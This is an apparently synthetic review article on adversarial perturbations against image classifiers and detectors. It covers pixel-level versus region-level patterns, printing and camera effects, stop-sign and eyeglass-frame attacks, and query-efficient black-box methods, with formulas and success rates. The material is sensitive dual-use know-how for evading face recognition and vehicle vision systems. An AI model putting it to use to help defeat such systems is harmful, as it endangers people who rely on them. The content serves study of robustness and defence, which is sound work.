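# Region-level and pixel-level adversarial perturbations in physical attacks

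## Pixel-level and region-level perturbations, and what a camera keeps

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image or object, chosen to make a computer vision model make a mistake. The model may be a classifier, which gives a whole image one label, or a detector, which locates objects in a scene and reports those whose score passes a confidence threshold. In a digital attack, the attacker edits the image file itself. In a physical attack, the attacker can only change what is in front of the camera, for example by sticking a printed pattern to a road sign, so the pattern reaches the model only as the camera records it. Work on digital attacks against neural networks dates from about 2013, and the first physical attacks were demonstrated in 2016.

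The patterns used in physical attacks range from a single plain shape to designs in which every pixel has its own colour, which often look like coloured static. Fine patterns give an attacker far more to adjust, but coarse ones are usually easier to make and, because of how a camera forms an image, more likely to reach the model intact.

### Gradient attacks and Lp limits

A neural network computes its output from the colour values of an image's pixels through a long series of arithmetic steps. During training, software measures the output's error with a loss function, J, calculates how J would change if each of the network's internal weights changed slightly, and adjusts the weights to reduce J. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and calculate how J would change if each colour value changed slightly. The result is the gradient of J with respect to the image. It contains one number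 for each colour value, and the number's sign shows whether raising or lowering that value would make the network's answer worse.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

The attack moves every colour value in the image x up or down by the same small amount ε, depending on the gradient. In its best-known demonstration, an ε equal to the smallest step of an 8-bit image changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photograph.

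The number ε limits the size of the perturbation, measured with an Lp norm, and is used as a proxy for invisibility. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) describes three common norms: L0 counts the changed pixels, L2 is the Euclidean distance between the original and perturbed images, and L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel. Under an L∞ limit of 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, an attacker may alter the whole image but may not change any value by more than 8.

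Goodfellow and his co-authors used a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its own weight's sign, the output grows by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m the average size of a weight. With 100,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and an ε of 0.004, the output moves by 4, although no single input has moved noticeably. Random noise of the same size barely changes the output, because its positive and negative products tend to cancel. The attack therefore depends on matching the sign of each pixel's change to the sign of its weight.

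An Lp norm doesn't depend on how the pixel changes are arranged. A checkerboard of +8 and −8 has the same L0, L2 and L∞ norms as a uniform brightening by 8, and shuffling the pixels of a perturbation leaves all three unchanged. This matters a lot when a camera photographs a printed perturbation, but hardly at all when the model receives the file directly.

Computing the gradient requires the model's internals, so the attack is white-box. A black-box attacker has only the model's outputs, and either queries the model many times or prepares the perturbation on another model and hopes that it transfers. Guesmi and colleagues call transfer attacks grey-box, while many experimental papers call them black-box.

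### What the attacker can vary

Pixel-level and region-level perturbations differ in the variables the attacker controls. In a pixel-level perturbation, the attacker sets each pixel's colour separately, so a pattern of 200 by 200 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 120,000 degrees of freedom. In a region-level perturbation, the attacker chooses the shape, position and colour of one or a few connected areas. A plain disc needs six numbers: two for its centre, one for its radius and three for its colour. A limit on each pixel's change makes little sense for a disc of black tape, so attackers who work with regions usually limit the area, the number of shapes or the choice of colours instead.

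Patches with free pixels fall between these two. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues dropped the requirement that changes be small and let the attacker replace one area of the image. Each pixel inside that area was still a separate variable. They trained the patch to raise the expected probability of a chosen class, "toaster", over random images, positions, rotations and scales, which made it universal, meaning that one patch could be used in any scene. In a white-box test, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed patch beside the banana, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. On a third-party phone app, the printed patch had some effect, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the image. They suggested this might be because they had not optimised the patch for printing.

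A patch of this kind combines a region-level outline with pixel-level contents. Its large colour changes help it survive being photographed, but the camera can lose any fine detail inside it as easily as the detail in a full-image perturbation.

### From the print to the model's input

A printer can reproduce only a limited range of colours, and does so imprecisely. Some attackers penalise unprintable colours with the non-printability score (NPS). *TRAP* (2026), an attack on models that control robots, instead photographs a printed colour board and trains a small network to predict how the colours shift, because a patch optimised only in digital form generally fails once printed.

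The camera's distance from the print determines how many pixels the print covers, and a slanting view squeezes it further in one direction. The lens blurs the image, and each sensor element records a single value for the light from a small area of the scene. Sensor noise also changes the pixels. In the experiments of *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), most pixels differed between consecutive captures of the same scene. The camera's software then processes the image, and differences in this processing between cameras can strongly affect an attack's stability, according to the review of earlier work in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026). Finally, the vision software resizes the image to fit the model's input, which mixes neighbouring pixels again.

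Blur, sampling and shrinking each replace a value with an average over its neighbourhood. The table is for a grey print with a perturbation of 16 levels, seen by a camera so far away that one camera pixel covers a block of n by n printed cells. It gives the perturbation that remains in the camera pixel.

| Pattern on the print | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating +16 and −16, as on a checkerboard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
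| Independent random choice of +16 or −16 (typical size) | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Flat region of +16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

In the checkerboard, half the cells cancel the other half. If n is odd, one cell is left over, which for n = 3 contributes 16/9, or about 1.8. For independent noise, the average of n² values has a standard deviation n times smaller than that of a single value. The flat region keeps its full strength only in its interior, because camera pixels on the boundary average values from inside and outside the region. A region smaller than a camera pixel is also weakened by averaging.

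For the linear model, averaging weakens the attack more than the table suggests. The expected effect on the output falls by a factor of n² if neighbouring weights have unrelated signs and software enlarges the averaged image back to the size for which the attacker calculated the perturbation. This is because the changes are about n times weaker and most no longer match the weights they were meant for. At n = 4, a sixteenth of the expected effect remains. If all the weights in a block share a sign, averaging does not weaken the attack.

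This arithmetic covers only whether a perturbation survives the camera. A flat region may be captured perfectly and still not change the model's answer, and with six variables an attacker has few ways to improve it. How coarse a perturbation should be has to be settled by experiment. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) tested an intermediate design against YOLOv2, a person detector. During training they grouped a patch's pixels into "superpixels", small clusters of uniform colour whose borders and colours the optimiser could change. They measured average precision, a detection score set here at 100 for images without a patch, so a lower score means a stronger attack. A conventional free-pixel patch reduced the score to 25.0, and two superpixel patches reduced it to 22.2 and 16.3. Imposing the clusters after training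 gave a weaker attack, with a score of 30.6. Patches with fewer than roughly 1,000 superpixels were ineffective.

In the physical test, they showed the patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures, at 2 to 9 metres. The effect of every trained patch tended to weaken with distance, with erratic spikes, and the superpixel patches did better than the conventional one at most distances. This is modest support for the averaging argument. The conventional patch was already trained with a smoothness penalty (total variation, the sum of colour differences between neighbouring pixels), and the group chose its two superpixel patches from a large sweep of settings, so selection may explain part of the gap. Those patches also had 3,600 and 4,000 clusters, which makes them very different from a single disc.

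### The dispute of 2016 and 2017

When the first physical experiments appeared, nobody knew whether pixel-level perturbations would survive being photographed. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) perturbed images for the classifier Inception v3, printed them at 600 dots per inch, and photographed the pages with a phone under ordinary indoor light, pointing it roughly straight at the paper. They did not prepare the perturbations for printing. Software used codes in the corners of the page to crop each picture and restore its shape. Each test used 102 images.

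They compared the one-step method with iterative versions, which change pixels by one intensity level per step over many steps and clip the result to the L∞ limit. They measured the destruction rate, which is the share of adversarial images misclassified as files that the classifier labels correctly after they are printed and photographed. At ε = 16, this rate was 12.5% for the one-step method and 72.2% for an iterative method that targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability. As files, the iterative images were far more effective, reducing the classifier's accuracy to 1.0%, compared with 36.3% for the one-step images. In photographs they were less effective, with accuracy at 60.0% for the iterative images and 36.4% for the one-step images.

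Kurakin and his co-authors attributed the reversal to the iterative methods' subtler patterns, which depend on fine co-adaptation between pixels. Separate digital tests fit this explanation. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the one-step and basic iterative examples, whereas blur, noise and JPEG compression could destroy 80 to 90% of iterative ones. A brightness change shifts neighbouring pixels together, so it preserves the fine differences between them that blur averages out.

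Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that distance and angle keep changing as a car approaches a sign. They perturbed photographs of stop signs with three attack methods, printed them on A4 paper and ran a YOLO detector on photographs of the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. For the iterative attack, the destruction rate rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres. They then made larger prints, still smaller than a real sign, attached them one at a time to an actual stop sign, and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely misread the perturbed signs. Its clearest error, a "sports ball", lasted two frames. They argued that a simple majority vote over successive frames would be enough to protect a car.

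At 1.5 metres the detector found only 28 of the 100 unperturbed prints, so the 86% is based on a small sample. Lu and colleagues also describe the attack as weak, because it targeted some detector outputs unrelated to stop signs. Perturbations computed against a traffic-sign classifier with the one-step method, by contrast, worked better from further away, with a destruction rate of 70% at 0.5 metres and 22% at 1.5. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the coarser patterns of these perturbations, which fits the averaging argument. The evidence is weak, though, because the test used only 30 prints, and at 1.5 metres the detector found only nine of them without any perturbation.

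The reply came within about a week. OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) conceded that ordinary adversarial images fail under transformation, and gave an example in which enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 undid the attack. It also presented images that fooled a classifier across many scales and angles. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, described the general method, Expectation over Transformation (EOT). In place of a single image, the attacker optimises an average over random viewing conditions t:

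maximise E[ log P(target class | t(x′)) − λ · distance(t(x′), t(x)) ]

At each step, the software draws a new sample of rotations, scales, lighting changes and noise, applies them to the current perturbation, and follows the average gradient. The second term keeps the perturbed object looking close to the original after the transformation, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

EOT has no explicit smoothness term, but it discourages detail that the chosen views would erase. In the group's rendering model, each pixel of the rendered view is a weighted mix of pixels in the object's surface texture. The gradient flows back through the same weights, so texture pixels that always blend together get the same gradient. A fine alternation among those pixels leaves the rendered view unchanged, so it does not improve the attack objective.

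Across 1,000 flat images and 1,000 random transformations of each, the classifier returned the attacker's chosen class 96.4% of the time on average. For 200 simulated three-dimensional objects, the figure was 83.4%. The physical test used two 3D-printed objects, a turtle and a baseball, each photographed 100 times from many sides. Inception v3 classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and as a turtle in 2. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59 and as a baseball in 10.

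This established that physical adversarial objects exist. It answered the objection about distance less fully, because the simulated camera for the 3D objects stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 units away, while the stop-sign test had tripled the distance. The models were also classifiers, which don't have to find the object first, as a detector does. Athalye and colleagues also reported that a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation.

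The sceptics extended their argument to detectors in October 2017. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) showed that two standard detectors still recognised stop signs that another group had built to mislead a classifier. It found "currently no evidence" of patterns that would fool a detector across scale, angle and lighting. Two months later, some of the same researchers published such evidence in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They optimised a stop-sign pattern over frames from 12 videos of a camera approaching real signs. All three resulting patterns reliably fooled the detector Faster R-CNN when inserted into video. When printed as signs, two worked only occasionally. The third, which was much more extreme, went undetected in a drive-by video, though poor contrast with a tree behind the sign may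 have helped.

By the end of 2017, both sides had evidence that a perturbation must be more visible to work across viewpoints. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) qualifies this for fixed viewpoints. It repeated the print-and-photograph set-up with L∞ limits of 2 to 16, and printing again destroyed the standard perturbations. But when the attacker used a straight-through estimator, a way to pass gradients across a step that has none, small perturbations survived and in many cases brought the classifier's accuracy to zero. Software cropped and straightened each picture using printed markers, so the result does not extend to a sign seen from a moving car. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still describes flat prints in general as highly susceptible to failure across multiple views.

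### Success, practicality and visibility

*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a "trilemma" of effectiveness, stealthiness and robustness, in which most attacks give up some of one to gain another. For comparing fine and coarse patterns, more useful criteria are attack success (including robustness), practicality (how easy the object is to make and place) and visibility.

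The usual measure of success is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of cases in which the model errs as the attacker intended. Guesmi and colleagues divide successful attacks by all adversarial examples, whereas Wei and colleagues count only objects that the model recognised before the attack. In the stop-sign test at 1.5 metres, for example, the detector missed 73 of the 100 signs with the iterative perturbation, but it also missed 72 of the 100 clean ones. The ASR is 73% if every miss counts as a success, but only 14% among signs that the detector found when clean.

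An ASR also depends on the viewing conditions. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports it separately for each combination of distance and angle, with 20 trials of a 24-centimetre printed patch at each, and found the strongest effect at 1 to 1.5 metres. A patch can also cause errors simply by covering part of the object. A size-matched control, an unoptimised object of the same size, separates this effect from that of the pattern. In the superpixel study, a patch of random pixels lowered average precision only from 100 to 92, so most of the optimised patch's effect came from its pattern. Brown and colleagues used a picture of a real toaster as their control, and it was far less effective than the patch.

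An attack's practicality depends on the printing or cutting it requires, how precise its colour and placement must be, and what access the attacker needs to the object. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that an adversarial stop sign takes considerable effort and expertise, while anyone can put a bag over a sign or knock it down. Designers of self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

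The same paper notes that the changes to the stop signs were far from subtle, and were small only in the L0 sense of leaving most pixels alone. Size in an Lp norm is different from visibility to a person, especially for coarse shapes. A black rectangle is a very large change in L∞ but may still pass for ordinary vandalism. How much visibility matters to an attacker depends on who is watching. Brown and colleagues pointed out that many systems run without anyone checking each input, and that people who do notice a patch may take it for art.

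## Low-frequency and block-shaped changes to digital images

Most tests of whether coarse patterns can change a model's answer have used image files, where researchers can control the pattern exactly. They did not print or photograph the altered images, so the success rates apply only to image files. Almost all of this work concerns classifiers, and most of it dates from 2018 to 2020. Some groups built their perturbations from slowly varying waves, and others used blocks of uniform colour.

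### Building a perturbation from waves

Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness varies across an image. A clear sky contains mostly low frequencies, while grass or printed text contains many high ones. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns. A single-colour image of d by d pixels has d² patterns, one for each pair of whole numbers u and v from 0 to d − 1. The value of a pattern at pixel (x, y) is

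cos[π(x + ½)u / d] · cos[π(y + ½)v / d]

where u and v count the half-waves across the width and height. The transform gives each pattern a weight, called a coefficient, and the inverse transform adds up the weighted patterns to recover the image.

To restrict an attack to low frequencies, the attacker varies only the coefficients with small u and v and fixes the rest at zero. At each step, the attacker uses the inverse transform to turn the coefficients into a perturbation, adds it to the image, and computes the gradient for each pixel. The cosine transform then converts the pixel gradients into coefficient gradients, and the attacker discards the high-frequency ones and uses the rest to update the low-frequency coefficients. Each variable controls a wave that spans the whole image, so the perturbation is neither pixel-level nor region-level.

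*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) applied this restriction to a white-box attack that searches for the smallest successful change. The images were 224 by 224 pixel photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. In the table, the band width comes from the formula above, and the typical change is the square root of the average squared error, on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

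| Coefficients kept per colour | Variables | Narrowest light or dark band | Success rate | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 (all) | 150,528 | 1 pixel | 100% | 1.3 |
| 28 × 28 | 2,352 | 8 pixels | 100% | 2.1 |
| 14 × 14 | 588 | 17 pixels | 95.5% | 3.2 |
| 7 × 7 | 147 | 37 pixels | 56.0% | 3.2 |

Removing 98% of the variables did not lower the attack's success rate, although the perturbation had to be about 60% larger. Even with 147 variables, the attack worked on more than half the images. Very coarse patterns can therefore fool a classifier, at least when they cover the whole image.

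### Queries, defences and visibility

Limiting changes to low frequencies helps a black-box attacker search more efficiently. The boundary attack, for example, starts from random noise that the model misclassifies and moves towards the original image in random steps. It keeps a step only if the model is still wrong afterwards, so every rejected step wastes a query. Guo and colleagues found that random noise was most likely to change a label when they limited it to the 28 by 28 lowest-frequency coefficients, and least likely when they did not limit it.

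With low-frequency steps, the median number of queries fell from 4,020 to 1,128, a factor of about 3.6. The modified attack also used one query per step where the original used two, which accounts for a factor of two and leaves about 1.8 for the low-frequency steps. A second attack, which estimates the gradient from queries and aims for a chosen class, also improved by a factor of about 1.8, from 22,389 queries to 12,444.

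The group also tested JPEG compression and a reduction to 3 bits per colour value, two defences that simplify the image before classification. The low-frequency boundary attack fooled the classifier despite both defences within 30,000 queries, usually with small perturbations, while the ordinary boundary attack made no progress against either.

The advantage of a low-frequency attack depends on which frequencies it uses as well as on how few variables it has to search. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) compares attacks that keep the same number of coefficients (18% in a typical setting), taken from the low, middle or high part of the spectrum or chosen at random. The low-frequency attack beat the other three throughout.

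Sharma and colleagues attacked the undefended classifier NASNet and the four best defences from a 2017 competition. Each defence cleaned or transformed the image and passed it to a set of models, including one with adversarial training, which adds adversarial images to the training data. Low-frequency attacks generally did better than unrestricted ones against the defended models, and the winning defence's denoiser gave no protection against them beyond that of adversarial training. Against NASNet, however, restricting attacks to low frequencies weakened white-box attacks and did not improve transfer from other undefended models. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the defences had mostly reduced vulnerability to fine patterns. However, low-frequency perturbations prepared on other models could not cause the defended models to output a class chosen by the attacker.

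The advantage also disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. White-box success against an adversarially trained model fell from 54.6% with all coefficients to 37.0% with 8 by 8 and 26.5% with 4 by 4. The model already misclassified 12.9% of clean images, so the 4 by 4 attack added little to its error rate.

Coarse changes are easier to see than fine ones of the same norm. At an L∞ limit of 16, Sharma and colleagues could see the low-frequency perturbations but not the unrestricted ones, and they questioned whether the norm measures visibility. Guo and colleagues called their low-frequency perturbations imperceptible, probably because the changes were smaller, around two levels in the white-box test. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020), however, described both groups' perturbations as easy to see even at a small norm.

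JPEG compression discards fine detail, as a camera does, so the result against it is encouraging for a physical attacker. The experiment is still far from a test with a real object, because the perturbation covers the whole image, including background the attacker could not reach, and fits one picture at one alignment. A change of two levels would also have to remain effective despite printing errors and sensor noise.

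### Sensitivity across the frequency range

Early work often treated adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured sensitivity to each frequency by adding one wave at a time to test images, always with the same L2 norm, and counting the errors. Ordinarily trained models were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training greatly improved resistance to high frequencies but slightly reduced resistance to the lowest. With random noise confined to the very lowest frequencies, the adversarially trained model made more than twice as many errors as the ordinary one. This agrees with Sharma and colleagues' explanation of why the defences failed. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) cites other work that found the same weakness.

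Classifiers can use information from both low and high spatial frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained and tested models on heavily filtered ImageNet photographs. Accuracy stayed above 30% when only blurred patches of colour remained, and reached 50% when only fine detail that people can hardly see remained.

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, called it a misconception that adversarial perturbations are mainly high-frequency. They found that the frequencies of adversarial examples depend on the dataset and differ greatly between CIFAR-10 and datasets derived from ImageNet. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) identified the model's frequency bias as another cause of these differences. On CIFAR-10, perturbations still did substantial damage after either their high or their low frequencies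 were filtered out.

A black disc on a sign contains both low and high frequencies, because its interior is flat and its edge is sharp. Digital attacks that use uniform blocks therefore resemble stickers more closely than attacks that use smooth waves, which cannot reproduce a sharp edge.

### Why squares save queries

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced a black-box attack that uses only the model's scores. In its L∞ version, nearly every colour value is at the limit, either ε above or ε below the original. At each step, the attack picks a square at a random position and sets the change in each of its colour channels to +ε or −ε. It keeps the new square if the correct class's score falls relative to that of the highest-scoring other class. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, from about 50 pixels wide to about 3 in a 224-pixel image, so the search changes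 large areas first and adds detail later.

The reason for using squares is the structure of convolutional networks, the usual type of image classifier at the time. The first layer slides small filters over the image, and each filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it. A change can affect this sum most if it fills the filter window. For a fixed number of changed pixels, a square contains the most complete windows. With 36 pixels and a 3 by 3 filter, a 6 by 6 square contains 16 complete windows, and a 4 by 9 rectangle contains 14. A strip 2 pixels wide contains none, and scattered pixels contain few or none.

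This argument concerns the largest effect that a change of a given shape could have. A uniform square has that effect only where a filter's weights share a sign, so the support for uniform colour is experimental. The group compared several kinds of update on the classifier ResNet-50, with an L∞ limit of about 13 levels, and all of them eventually succeeded on every image.

| Update at each step | Average queries | Median queries |
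|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels, each with its own sign | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels, one sign per colour channel | 339 | 53 |
| Square, each pixel with its own sign | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle, one sign per colour channel | 93 | 16 |
| Square, one sign per colour channel | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the pixels into a square saved the most queries, and giving them a uniform colour roughly halved the average number again. The finished perturbation is finer than a single square, though, because it contains many overlapping squares and the attack begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Andriushchenko and colleagues used stripes because they found convolutional networks especially sensitive to them. On the classifier VGG-16 the median was a single query, so the stripes alone fooled it on at least half the images. A camera would average away much of such a pattern. The experiment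 shows that searching with blocks is efficient, which also matters to attackers who query a model to find single-colour stickers, but it does not show that a few blocks are enough to fool a classifier.

### Segments that follow the image

A superpixel attack replaces squares with segments that follow the image's content. SLIC, the common segmentation method, groups pixels by both colour and position, so a segment might cover part of a wall or a shirt and stop at its edge. Bagley and colleagues, who used SLIC for their physical patches, contrast these hard boundaries with the gradual colour transitions that a total variation penalty produces. They also describe an expected trade-off in which more segments make an attack more effective but less robust.

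*Superpixel Attack* (2025), first presented in 2023, changes the colour channels of each segment separately. Like Square Attack, it starts with a few large areas and moves on to many small ones. In a later comparison, it fooled Inception v3 on 87.2% of images.

That comparison comes from *SPARC*, a paper by Ho, Nguyen and Le at the ESANN conference in April 2026. Their attack hides random sets of image segments and uses the model's scores to estimate how much each segment contributes to the correct label. It then shifts the segments' colours, starting with the most important segments. For a targeted attack, it takes candidate changes from the differences between the original image and images of the target class. They compared it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with five attacks that they class as pixel-level: Square Attack, EigenBA, SimBA, the Parsimonious attack and BABIES-DCT.

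| Attack | Untargeted: queries | Untargeted: success | Targeted: queries | Targeted: success | Targeted: average L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 72 | 99.6% | 1,614 | 65.7% | 0.5 |
| EigenBA | 383 | 98.6% | 2,730 | 80.6% | 7.9 |
| Parsimonious | 997 | 96.5% | 5,075 | 63.4% | 8.4 |
| Square Attack | 1,100 | 92.9% | 16,746 | 78.0% | 3.0 |
| SimBA | 1,433 | 99.0% | 5,762 | 74.4% | 8.4 |
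| BABIES-DCT | 1,907 | 87.9% | 9,429 | 99.2% | 12.0 |

SPARC needed the fewest queries in both tests and had the highest success rate in untargeted attacks, but four of the five other methods succeeded more often in targeted attacks. It seems reasonable that a few uniform shifts can push an image out of its class more easily than into one particular class among a thousand.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using regions. SPARC's targeted perturbations were far smaller than the others, which may by itself explain some of the failures. The label "pixel-level" is also loose. Square Attack changes squares, the Parsimonious attack starts from a coarse grid, and BABIES-DCT, the most successful targeted attack, builds its changes from waves. The untargeted figures for Square Attack match its developers' published results for the L2 version. The L∞ version needed only 197 queries on the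 same classifier and succeeded on 99.7% of images. SPARC's 72 queries are still fewer, but the gap is much smaller than in the table.

### Free pixels inside a region

Some digital attacks change pixels freely but only within a chosen region, as the toaster patch does. Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020), in *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces Lp Norms of Adversarial Examples*, multiplied each step of an ordinary iterative attack by a mask of ones and zeros, so that only the chosen pixels could change. They started with perturbations that transferred from one classifier to another, then repeated the attack with changes confined to a central square, an outer frame or scattered pixels, covering 17 to 45% of the image. On average, 76% of the confined perturbations still transferred.

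Confining a perturbation to one region of an image almost always lowers its L0 norm, because fewer pixels change, but the effect on the L2 and L∞ norms varies. With a central square 90 pixels wide, the average L2 norm fell for all six pairs of models, in one case from 6.91 to 4.01, while the average L∞ norm rose for all six. Confining the perturbation to a frame often increased both norms. The averages for confined attacks cover only the images on which the attacks still transferred, and those images may have been easier to attack.

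*Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Image Patches Based on Network Explanations* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) chooses the region to change using Grad-CAM, a method that maps which parts of an image contribute most to a label. The attack changes only the parts above a threshold, with larger changes where the contribution is greater. It succeeded on every ImageNet test image and scored 0.99 on a similarity index where 1 means identical. The region covered 98,431 of 150,528 colour values, or 65% of the image. The paper's comparison of perturbation sizes with a standard whole-image attack is unreliable, because it gives that attack a limit of 16 but reports changes of up to 93% of the full colour range. For a physical attacker, a faint pattern with pixels set independently over most of the image has the same weakness as any other fine perturbation.

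### Smoothness used to hide the change

An attacker can make a perturbation smooth by restricting the search, as with waves and blocks, or by adding a penalty to the objective. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Eilers, Duhme and Jiang, 2026) reviews both approaches and studies how smoothness also depends on the value of p in the Lp norm, which affects how an attack distributes its changes across pixels. In a single step, the best change to a pixel is proportional to its gradient raised to the power 1/(p − 1). If one pixel's gradient is twice another's, its change is twice as large at p = 2 and four times as large at p = 1.5. Near p = 1, almost all of the change goes to a few pixels.

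They tested values of p from 1 to 2 on four datasets and nine models, including transformers. To compare the attacks fairly, they set the strength of each so that it cut accuracy to a third of its original value. Smoothness generally rose with p and levelled off at about 1.4, while sparsity, the concentration of change in a few pixels, peaked at about 1.3. The best compromise was between 1.3 and 1.5. The choice of p therefore has some effect on smoothness, but it does not guarantee that the perturbation forms connected regions.

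Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth adversarial examples*, wanted perturbations that people could not see even after magnification. Waves and squares ignore the picture underneath, so they can show up against a plain background. The group instead made each perturbation smooth where the original image is smooth, and let it change abruptly at the image's edges and in textured areas. The attack optimises a free pattern z, and a step called Laplacian smoothing converts it into the perturbation r that minimises

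(α/2) Σ wᵢⱼ ‖r̂ᵢ − r̂ⱼ‖² + (1 − α) ‖r − z‖²

The weight wᵢⱼ is large when pixels i and j are neighbours with similar colours in the original image, and r̂ is a rescaled version of r. The first term penalises differences between such pixels. The weight is small across an edge, so r can change sharply there. The second term keeps r close to z, and the constant α sets the strength of the smoothing.

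Against Inception v3, adding this smoothing step to a standard attack left success at 99% and reduced the average L2 size from 4.91 to 3.00. On a measure designed to match human judgement, 93% of the smoothed examples were less visible than the unsmoothed ones. However, a simpler attack without smoothing had both a higher success rate (100%) and a smaller L2 size (1.80). Smoothing also increased the time per image from 47 to 205 seconds.

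On an adversarially trained Inception v3, smoothing reduced white-box success from 95% to 75%. This need not conflict with Sharma and colleagues' finding that low-frequency attacks are especially effective against such models, because the two kinds of smoothness differ. Zhang and colleagues' perturbations keep sharp steps at edges and noise in textured areas, which a low-frequency restriction would remove. Cameras also tend to lose such detail, and because it follows the edges of one picture, it would no longer line up once the viewpoint changed.

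## Printed eyeglass frames and the total variation penalty

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues described printed eyeglass frames that made face-recognition networks misidentify the wearer. They fixed the outline of the frames, used software to choose the colour of each pixel inside it, and added a penalty on total variation (TV) to keep the colours of neighbouring pixels similar. Attackers have used the same penalty ever since, and *AdvSerial* (2026), an attack on pedestrian detectors, still calls it standard.

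### Changing the whole face or only the frames

The group studied dodging, where the wearer tries to be identified as anybody else, and impersonation, where the wearer tries to be identified as one particular person. The main attacks were white-box, against three networks that take a face image of 224 by 224 pixels and return a probability for each person they were trained to recognize. The largest, which other researchers had published, recognized 2,622 celebrities. The group adapted it into two smaller networks, for 10 and 143 people, that also recognized members of the team, who could then wear the frames.

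The first tests used image files. When the attack could change any pixel of the face, it succeeded for all 20 people in both dodging and impersonation, with an average change of 1.7 levels per pixel. Nobody could reproduce such a pattern on skin, and printing would not preserve it either, because printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 levels per pixel, more than 13 times the size of the perturbation.

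The frames cover about 6.5% of the face image, or roughly 3,260 pixels with 9,800 colour values. The attack could change colours by any amount, but only within the frames. In image files, it still succeeded every time, except in impersonation against the largest network, where the success rate was 91.7%.

In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) later measured how much a limit on each pixel would have weakened the attack. They attacked four face-recognition networks by adding eyeglass frames to image files. They counted a dodge only if the correct person's probability fell below 1%, and an impersonation only if the target's exceeded 92%. The ranges below cover the four networks.

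| Largest change allowed per colour value | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| 12% of the full range | 37–85% | 3–13% |
| 47% of the full range | 100% | 78–100% |
| No limit | 100% | 88–100% |

The attack with the tightest limit also ran for only 100 steps, while the others ran for 300, which may partly explain why it was weaker. The looser limit preserved most of the attack's success but did not make the frames look more realistic. In an online study, 301 participants took 30% of the limited frames for real eyeglass designs, compared with 31% of the unlimited ones. Capping each pixel's change was therefore of little use for an object that people can plainly see, and restricting the changes to a fixed area was more useful.

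### The three-part objective

To design frames for printing, the 2016 group minimised

Σ loss(x + r, target) + 0.15 · TV(r) + 0.25 · NPS(r)

where r is the perturbation and x runs over a set of photographs of the attacker without the frames. The loss is low when the network gives the target a high probability. For dodging, the attacker instead maximises the loss for the correct person. TV(r) is the total variation of the pattern, and NPS(r) is its non-printability score, the penalty on unprintable colours.

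The software started with frames of a single colour, such as yellow, and followed the gradient for up to 300 steps. At each step it moved the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, because glasses shift on a face. Like Expectation over Transformation, these movements should discourage detail finer than a few pixels, even without the TV term. A full run took about 4.4 hours on a laptop, which was too long for a broad search for the best weights, so 0.15 and 0.25 are values that the group found effective.

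To find the printable colours, the group printed a palette covering a fifth of the colour space, photographed it, and reduced the more than 10,000 resulting colours to a set P of 30. The score of a pixel with colour p̂ is a product of distances:

NPS(p̂) = ∏ |p̂ − p|, over all p in P

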